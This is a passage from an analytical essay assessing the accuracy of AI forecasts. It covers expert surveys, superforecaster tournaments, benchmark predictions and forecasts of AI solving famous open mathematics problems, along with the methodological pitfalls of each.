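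The argument is plausible, but it relies on hindsight. Supporters of any failed method can say that it only needs a bigger computer, and most of them will be wrong. gwern accepts that the early supporters of neural networks had no compelling reply. They could point to the brain, but their networks were crude imitations of it, and aircraft had already shown that engineers don't need to copy nature closely. He also says that deep learning could not have arrived decades earlier under any circumstances, a claim nobody can test.

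Specialists in the 1990s had decent reasons to doubt neural networks, but they mistakenly treated results from small computers as evidence about the method itself. When a specialist dismisses a method, it is useful to ask whether it is improving faster than its rivals as computing power grows, as well as whether it performs worse now.

### What a list of predictions cannot show

The entries in a list like the one above were not chosen at random, so counting the right and wrong ones is a poor way to judge experts in general. Suppose scientists make 1,000 predictions and 800 come true. If people keep repeating half of the wrong ones, because they are funny or embarrassing, but only one in twenty of the right ones, they will remember 100 failures and 40 successes. Judged by a list of those remembered predictions, the forecasters would seem to have been right 29% of the time instead of 80%.

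The AI Forecast Ledger collects the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026, it had settled five of its eleven entries and found only one of the five correct. Loud predictions are probably bolder than most, so these results are weak evidence about specialists who make more cautious ones. The results also depend on how the Ledger judges each prediction. It judged Hinton's by whether the number of radiologists had fallen, although the claim it recorded was that deep learning would outperform them.

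Muehlhauser found the same difficulty in a more serious collection of 65 published forecasts of when machines would reach roughly human intelligence. Only five came from the earliest AI scientists, while 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s and 23 came from one person's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The compilers were working with a research institute that one of those futurists had co-founded, so they may mostly have found forecasts by people in their own circle. Muehlhauser warned against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in these forecasts.

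Some famous mistakes are also less clear-cut than they look. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the article had other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. But in the same passage he predicted that people would keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve handling rough, unpredictable surroundings or dealing with others face to face. That prediction has held up much better, though it is rarely quoted.

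Good warnings are also easy to forget. In 1984, during a boom in "expert systems" (programs that applied rules taken from human specialists), senior AI researchers publicly discussed the danger of excessive expectations. They called the collapse they feared an "AI winter". Anyone who remembers only the boom would conclude that everyone in the field had expected too much.

Vague forecasts are either left off the list or stay on it without ever being proved wrong. John McCarthy, another founder of AI research, said in 1978 that domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away", a range so wide that he could hardly be wrong. Marcus's claim about "genuine comprehension" and LeCun's about "human-level" intelligence have no deadline and no agreed test. LeCun's claim about the table was a much better forecast because anyone could check it, but it is the one that damaged his reputation.

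Most specialists left no forecast to check. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contained nothing about how fast the field would advance, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason to write about it than optimists did. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, to be more hopeful about thinking machines. Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, replied that he did not know what was going to happen, which was a sensible answer but can't be scored as a forecast.

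## How accurate have surveys of AI researchers been?

Surveys can put the same questions to all respondents, including specialists who never give interviews, whereas famous predictions come mostly from people who like making them. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Most of the questions have stayed almost the same, so the surveys show how opinion has changed, and enough time has passed to check some of the early forecasts.

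### Who answered

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, to take its survey. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues found working email addresses for 18,459 authors, sent several reminders and offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people (15%) responded.

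Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had a response rate of 15%, which could have biased its results. One reader who commented on it suspected that researchers who are not worried about AI had ignored the survey and would have answered differently. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers this kind of criticism by pointing out that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Another recent survey of AI researchers, of similar size, had a response rate of 4%.

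AI Impacts measured only one large bias in forecasts of dates, and it makes progress look slower. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who responded expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than other respondents did. A more representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite concern, that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists. People who expect little from AI are presumably less likely to make a career in it, and sending reminders to invitees cannot correct for that.

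### From answers to a date

The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible. The survey team defines the term as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science.

Each respondent gives three points, for example a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2090. The analysts then fit a smooth curve to these points, using a standard family of curves called gamma distributions. The curve Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to high-level machine intelligence within t years. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually passes near the three points and not exactly through them. Some people answer "never", which the analysts enter as 100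 million years. Finally they average the curves of all N respondents:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

The headline date is the year in which F reaches 50%.

This date can move a long way when only a few people change their minds. Suppose five of eleven researchers are sure that the machines will exist by 2040, and six are sure that they won't exist before 2100. The average probability stays at 45% from 2040 until 2100, so the headline date, when it reaches 50%, is 2100 at the earliest. If one of the six changes sides, the average reaches 55% in 2040, and the headline date becomes at least 60 years earlier. Real answers are much more spread out, which makes such jumps smaller. But *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgement calls.

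| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The larger pool of people invited in 2023 does not seem to explain this, because authors from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to everyone else. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is a more likely cause. Forecasts for individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and the forecasts for 11 of the 32 tasks in both surveys moved later.

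Some of the same researchers had earlier moved their forecasts in the other direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a similar survey that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019. Their new respondents gave 2060 as the 50% date, much the same as in 2016, but the researchers who had also answered in 2016 moved from 2062 to 2076. The comparison is not exact because Zhang and colleagues had reworded many questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Still, these researchers postponed the date by 14 years while language models were improving quickly, in a period that included OpenAI's release of GPT-2.

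AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. More than 1,000 researchers took part, as Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

### How the wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues ask about every date in two ways. Half of the respondents say how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half say how likely the event is within set numbers of years (10, 20 and 40 for high-level machine intelligence). Both groups are estimating how the probability rises over time, so their answers should agree on average. In 2023, however, the 50% date was 17 years away for the group that gave years and 34 years away for the group that gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 is a blend of the two.

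The same thing happened in 2016. Respondents who named the year by which the chance would reach 50% typically chose one 40 years away, while those who named probabilities typically gave only a 30% chance at 40 years. Nobody knows which set of answers is more accurate.

The difference between "all tasks" and "all occupations" is even larger. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job too. The forecast date for occupations should be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI Impacts Survey* that this contrast "makes no sense". Each respondent may have been consistent, because AI Impacts gave the two questions to different random groups, but random groups of this size should have nearly the same opinions.

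Grace and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Respondents were told to assume that science continues undisturbed only in the question about tasks. They may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may predict when employers will replace workers instead of when they could. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would take over very late. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, which include their own.

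The effects of question wording suggest that many AI researchers make their estimates on the spot instead of deriving them from a worked-out model of progress. With such a model, they could calculate either a year or a probability and get consistent answers, just as an astronomer who calculates the date of the next eclipse gives the same date however the question is phrased.

Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of various inputs, such as funding, training data or researchers' effort. On average, respondents thought the falling cost of computing mattered most, but their estimates for every input varied widely. A surprising number said that halving an input would have made no difference or would have stopped progress completely. Some may have misunderstood the question, but a group with a shared understanding of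 what drives progress would probably have agreed more closely.

Rough guesses can still be useful, since the average of many guesses is often more accurate than a typical guess. This works when some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors cancel out. The wording of a question pushes many people's answers in the same direction, so surveying more people does not remove its effect.

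### Checking the 2016 forecasts

Nobody can yet score the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence. But the 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, such as transcribing speech, folding laundry and winning at poker. A reviewer checked these in February 2023, using answers from respondents who named years. The survey defined a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, so the reviewer compared forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with what AI systems had publicly done by a year later.

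The reviewer judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, when the median forecasts implied about nine. This gives the researchers a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, of 0.21. The reviewer rounded each median forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, usually downwards:

| Rounded forecast | Tasks | Done by February 2023 | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
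| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21. Most of the 6.80 comes from six tasks that AI did sooner than the researchers had thought likely. The rounding makes little difference, since linear interpolation of the probabilities between the stated points gives about 0.22.

The reviewer calculated that the score would have been 0.26 if every date had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if every date had been sooner by the same factor. On this evidence, the researchers were neither much too hopeful nor much too sceptical overall. However, the margin may be smaller than these figures suggest, because applying the same rounding to the published medians gives only 0.24 for the later dates and 0.25 for the sooner ones.

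A score of 0.21 is also less impressive than it sounds, because someone who gave every task a 31% chance would have scored the same. Doing so would have required knowing in advance that about 31% of the tasks would be done, and the researchers' forecasts were close to that on average. But specialists should also be able to say which tasks will come first. The researchers had some success at this, since randomly shuffling their forecasts among the tasks worsens the score to about 0.27 on average. They also gave too low a chance to many tasks that AI soon did, which cancelled out the gain from ordering the tasks better.

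AI progressed faster than the surveyed researchers expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics. They forecast that AI would have a 50% chance of writing good Python code by 2026, and the same chance of answering open-ended questions by then. It could do both by early 2023. They expected a program to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, but a reviewer found none that had done so by 2023.

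The score also depends on when one checks. The researchers expected AI to need until 2051 to match the best students in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In 2023 this forecast added almost nothing to the error, because AI was still far from matching them. But the forecast turned out to be about 25 years too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best student scored 90.

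### Deciding whether a task is done

Several of the reviewer's verdicts were open to dispute. For example, the programming task requires a system to write code for standard procedures such as sorting a list, given only a description and some examples. OpenAI's Codex could do this, but it had learned from public code that contained such procedures. The reviewer counted the task as done, taking "given" to refer to what the system receives when it is used, but a stricter judge could reasonably take it to include the training data as well.

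"As well as a human" can be just as unclear. The speech transcription task required only the performance of a typical person, and OpenAI's Whisper transcribed English nearly as well as professionals, who are presumably better than that. In the strategy game StarCraft II, DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten many professional players, but it had beaten Serral, one of the very best, only under conditions that handicapped him. The reviewer first counted AlphaStar's record as a success and later as a failure.

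A task may also be feasible before any AI system has publicly done it, because a laboratory may be able to do it but not have tried, or may have done it in secret. Counting only public successes therefore makes progress look slower than it was.

Such decisions can easily change the overall result. If a judge reclassifies a task with a 10% forecast from not done to done, its squared gap rises from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to the average over 32 tasks. Two such changes would raise the researchers' score from 0.21 to 0.26. The reviewer was 90% confident only that the number of tasks done was between 7 and 15.

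### The 2022 and 2023 forecasts

The later surveys seem to have done worse, although nobody has scored them as thoroughly. In the summer of 2022, respondents estimated that AI was about five years away from doing several tasks that ChatGPT could do a few months later. They gave a similar estimate for at least one task that AI had arguably done already. This second mistake may be less excusable than not foreseeing ChatGPT, because it suggests that some respondents did not follow progress outside their own specialty.

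In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks. Respondents expected most of them to be feasible within ten years. The table compares some of their forecasts with the situation in late 2026:

| Task | Year of 50% chance | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments, from a specification | 2028 or earlier | Done |
| Download an open language model and improve it by further training | 2028 or earlier | Done |
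| Repeat the study in a leading machine-learning paper | 2035 | Depends on the paper and the standard |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | Not done |
| Research and write a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference | 2042 | Depends on who judges the paper |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 | Done, if people may choose the theorems |

The forecasts for the two programming tasks were fairly good, since both systems arrived somewhat early but not decades early. The forecast of 2045 for publishable theorems was much worse. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, according to Todd. The 2016 version of this task also required the system to think of the theorems itself, so a strict judge might not count the task as done, but the forecast would still be poor. Even in December 2024, Todd reports, the median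 forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

The errors do not all go in the same direction, because a robot electrician still seems far off. Researchers estimated that a machine able to wire a house was only 17 years away, and that one able to produce publishable mathematics was 22 years away. It now looks as if they had the two in the wrong order. Many people assume that work they find hard will also be hard for a machine, and specialists seem to do this too.

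### Do more experienced researchers answer differently?

In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers' dates for human-level AI did not differ significantly by years in the field or number of citations. One might expect experienced researchers and newcomers to give different dates if working on AI taught people when it would reach human level. Answers also varied little between respondents from the two original conferences and the full sample, which covered more specialties. This comparison is only a rough test of whether subfield matters, because each conference accepts papers on many subjects.

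The 11-year difference between the forecasts of people who took their first degree in Asia and those of everyone else was larger than any effect of experience. Where people studied is unlikely to give them much insight into the future of AI, but it may influence how optimistic they are about technology in general. That optimism seems to affect their forecasts more than another ten years of research does.

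Survey respondents who had thought more about the social effects of very capable machines gave a median chance of 9% that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. This could mean that thinking about the subject makes people more worried, or that worried people think about it more. Because the question was about the consequences of AI rather than when it will arrive, the difference does not show that careful thought leads to better forecasts of capabilities.

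In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked 912 respondents whether users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a typical advanced system's choices, meaning a correct and intelligible account of its internal process. 20% thought this more likely than not, and the median answer was a 10% to 40% chance. For 2043, 69% thought it likely that some of the most advanced systems would frequently surprise people. Most researchers apparently do not expect to have a detailed mechanistic understanding of AI systems soon, so they can hardly be relying on one when they forecast what AI will do.

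### A finding that came from a spreadsheet

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a collection of published predictions and concluded that experts and non-experts predicted much the same dates for human-level AI. For years, people who doubted the value of expert forecasts could cite this as evidence that AI researchers had no special knowledge of the subject.

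In 2016 Katja Grace noticed that the data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column labelled "expert authority", one of several that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. It seems to have covered both experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on experts' opinions. An expert who used a model or an argument would have ended up in the other group. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that their finding came from this mistake.

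The correction removes a reason to think that experts and other people predict alike, but it does not show that experts predict better. Even if the finding had been correct, it would have shown that the two groups gave similar dates, not that they were equally accurate. If outsiders take their dates from experts quoted in newspapers, the two groups will agree however much the experts know.

### Grace's case for asking anyway

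Grace and her colleagues point out that the respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, that they disagree widely, and that small differences in wording change their answers. Grace does not claim that these surveys are reliable, but in the *FAQ* she gives two reasons for asking researchers anyway.

A survey can correct false beliefs about what researchers think, and it is good evidence of their views even if every forecast in it turns out to be wrong. For example, survey answers show that many researchers worry about AI causing a catastrophe, although people have often said that nobody who works in AI does.

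Grace's other reason is that people cannot avoid guessing. A government deciding whether to regulate a technology relies on a guess about what the technology will do, even if no official writes down a probability. Grace would prefer a trustworthy quantitative model, but where there isn't one, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates and as a reason to study the subject more carefully, rather than acting on the exact dates.

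This is a good argument for consulting researchers, but not for relying on the headline date. An official who reads only "2047" might plan for that year, while one who knows that two wordings of the question produced 2040 and 2057 would ask whether the plan makes sense for both dates. The argument is also stronger for questions on which researchers have shown some skill, such as which programming tasks AI will be able to do in the next few years, than for the question of when machines will do everything.

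## Do AI specialists forecast AI better than skilled forecasters from outside?

Testing whether AI researchers' expertise helps them forecast requires people without that expertise to answer the same questions. Superforecasters are the obvious choice because they have proved their accuracy on other subjects. Most of them finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament on world events that a US intelligence research agency held in the early 2010s, and the others earned the title on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. If they predict AI as well as the people who study it, technical knowledge adds little to what a careful outsider can find out.

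### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) over the next four years. One benchmark, MATH, consists of competition problems for school students. The best system at the time scored about 7%, and the forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022. On June 30, 2022, Google announced that its model Minerva had scored 50%, which the forecasters had not expected until 2025. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where they predicted 57% and the best model reached 67.5%. But they slightly overestimated how well image-recognition systems would resist deliberately altered pictures.

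Specialists had not foreseen the jump in mathematics either. When Steinhardt and his colleagues released the MATH benchmark in 2021, they wrote that enlarging models would be an impractical way to reach strong mathematical reasoning if existing trends continued. Steinhardt was surprised by how much progress the forecasters expected.

Jacob Steinhardt collected several groups' predictions of AI performance in June 2023. In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023), he judged that he and the users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had done best, followed by a group of AI specialists and then by generalists. This is weak evidence that expertise helps, because the ranking depends mainly on the benchmarks MATH and MMLU, and a model that does unexpectedly well on one will probably do so on the other.

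### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a much larger comparison from June to October 2022. In this tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They also spent months trying to change each other's minds, with little success (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

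By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned what AI could do: the best scores on MATH, on MMLU and on QuALITY (a test of reading long texts), and whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

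| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave the actual outcomes two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, but they also considered them unlikely. If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

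The experts' lead disappeared over all 38 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering on their own subjects were almost equally accurate, and the best group of participants beat the worst by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between a forecaster in the middle of the field and one who does better than 57% of it. Both groups did far better than the public. However, individual participants did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

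One reason the experts did better on AI but not overall may be that they expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on two questions about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

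The experts who stayed in the tournament may have differed from typical researchers in their opinions about AI as well as in their knowledge of it. According to the tournament's report, as quoted in a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, two analysts classified applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about advanced AI. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

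On some questions, very few AI experts gave forecasts. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that only five estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Their median probability that he would say so by 2050 was 46%. In a survey after the tournament, 23 AI experts gave a median of 20% for AGI by 2070, under a stricter definition that required AI to replace human labour fully and cheaply or transform the economy to the same degree. With so few people and such different definitions, neither figure is strong evidence of what AI specialists think.

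### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the institute has put new questions about AI to a standing panel every month or two. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe several improvements on earlier surveys. Each question comes with rules for deciding the answer, and the organisers pay more for accurate forecasts and can follow the same people for years. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the typical superforecaster spent 90.

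The panel's experts are a broader group than AI specialists. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Computer scientists and industry staff make up fewer than half of the 339 experts. People with ties to effective altruism were again more willing to take part. They made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered, but giving their answers less weight hardly changed the results.

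Some of the panel's forecasts can already be checked, at least provisionally. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a researcher hours or days. LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming. In his review of October 2026, Todd compares many of the panel's forecasts with what has happened since:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
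| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% within weeks |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most people about 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of US work done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most people about 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

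All five forecasts were too low. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He is not a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030 and many people had accused him of believing company hype. But he also lists his own mistakes, most of which were underestimates. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

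Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too low. At the start of 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test may represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Neither mistake has much to do with how neural networks work, and he had corrected both by the end of the year.

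The FrontierMath result probably exaggerates how wrong the panel's forecasts were. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected errors in 42% of its problems in June 2026. A model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, so the correction raised scores. If all of those problems had wrong keys, a perfect model could have scored at most 58% before June, though the true effect was presumably smaller. Part of the rise from about 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% therefore came from correcting the test, which nobody had asked the panel to predict.

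The programming result is also less precise than it looks. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* described it after OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33%, the median expert's forecast for 2030. A reader pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so each additional solution adds almost seven points. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the previous leaders had solved one each and three between them. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%. The experts were clearly too cautious, but on such a short test a few more solutions can easily push a score past a forecast.

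In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster from outside AI who also works on the panel, explains how he estimated the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide. He checked the definitions, read about Waymo's history and found that its business was roughly doubling every year. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024, so three doublings give 2.2% for 2027 and three more give 17.3% for 2030. The median expert predicted 7.3% for 2027 and 20% for 2030. Mayland thinks the experts gave too little weight to regulation and to the work of opening in one city after another. The 2027 outcome will be a useful test because he expects slower progress than the experts do, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

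Superforecasters sometimes expect faster progress than AI experts do. The panel also predicted when AI would beat superforecasters' 2024 record on ForecastBench, a forecasting test. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many who chose an early date thought the milestone would mean little. Many of the questions are about weather, sport and share prices, which suit a machine with plenty of data, and testers try so many systems that one may pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in playing down the milestone. But these are sensible reasons to expect an early date, and superforecasters could see them because they know how forecasting tests work.

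### A question that people misunderstood

The panel's most widely quoted figure doesn't show who expects faster progress. The organisers asked experts what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress, meaning that AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days. The average answer was 23%, which the first report wrongly presented as the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030. Yarrow Bouchard noticed the error, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, analyses it in detail.

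The two questions can have quite different answers. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, they expect 10% to say so by mistake. The panel's scoring rule penalises squared errors, so their best answer is the average they expect:

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

Another panellist who is certain that progress will not be rapid, but expects a quarter of the panel to misjudge it, would answer 25%. The two disagree about AI but give nearly the same number. At least one superforecaster has said that he misread the question, and others probably did too, since they had three and a half pages of text to read.

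The institute corrected its report. Ezra Karger, a co-author, defended the design, saying that predictions about the panel's votes can be scored even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. He also pointed out that this was one of 18 questions and that the main findings did not depend on it. That is fair, but the score in 2030 will partly measure how well panellists understand one another.

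### The AI Digest survey

People who follow AI closely did better in a smaller exercise. Around the end of 2024, 421 readers of the AI Digest, a site that explains developments in AI, predicted what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some academic or professional experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, far earlier than the typical published researcher did.

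| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts are good, with errors in both directions. The respondents did worse at forecasting AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

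The survey cannot show who forecasts best, because no panel of superforecasters or group of established researchers answered the same questions. But it does show how much one piece of news can affect forecasts. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this score was already above the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. The two groups presumably understood neural networks about equally well and differed mainly in whether they had heard about o3.

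In the survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made bolder predictions about the benchmarks than the others did, but they were no more accurate. Those who expected it later did very slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance.

### Famous open problems in mathematics

The worst forecasting failures concern mathematical research. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem was about 2054. The survey gave the Millennium Prize Problems as an example. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each, and mathematicians had solved only one of them.

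The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel considered a similar question in August and September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) records that 277 experts answered that month's survey, including 63 computer scientists. They had to say how likely it was that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or give substantial help in solving one:

| Forecaster | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
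|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | – | 20.4% | 60% |
| Median superforecaster | – | 20.5% | – |
| Dan Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |
| Benjamin Todd | 7% | – | – |

If the experts' probability rises steadily between 2030 and 2040, it passes 50% in about 2037, some 17 years before the researchers' date. Part of the difference may come from the wording, because the panel could count a human proof to which AI had made an essential contribution. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least 81% for 2040 and another quarter giving 30% or less. On this question, unlike on the benchmarks, the experts had no lead over the superforecasters.

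Mayland reached his higher figure mostly by deciding whom to believe. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said early in 2025 that his company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. Mayland could not check this by studying the mathematics, so he considered how seriously to take Hassabis. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make this kind of progress. Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people to predict this and reports that Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

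In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize Problem about the equations for the flow of liquids and gases. The researchers' median date was therefore about 28 years too late, and Marcus was also wrong. Schmidt was right, but one correct prediction does not show that he has a reliable method, especially as he is not a machine-learning researcher and bold predictions of AI progress are common.

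The panel's scoring will nevertheless favour some of the people who expected no solution. A solution counts only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts it, and the institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so a solution from September 2026 cannot qualify by the end of 2027. Mayland said 2% because he had read the rules. He will earn an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004 for that date, while someone who foresaw the solution and said 90% would score 0.81. Todd calls his 7% "woefully off", but it will also score well. Even the answer for 2030 is uncertain, because the institute took seven years to recognise the one earlier solution.

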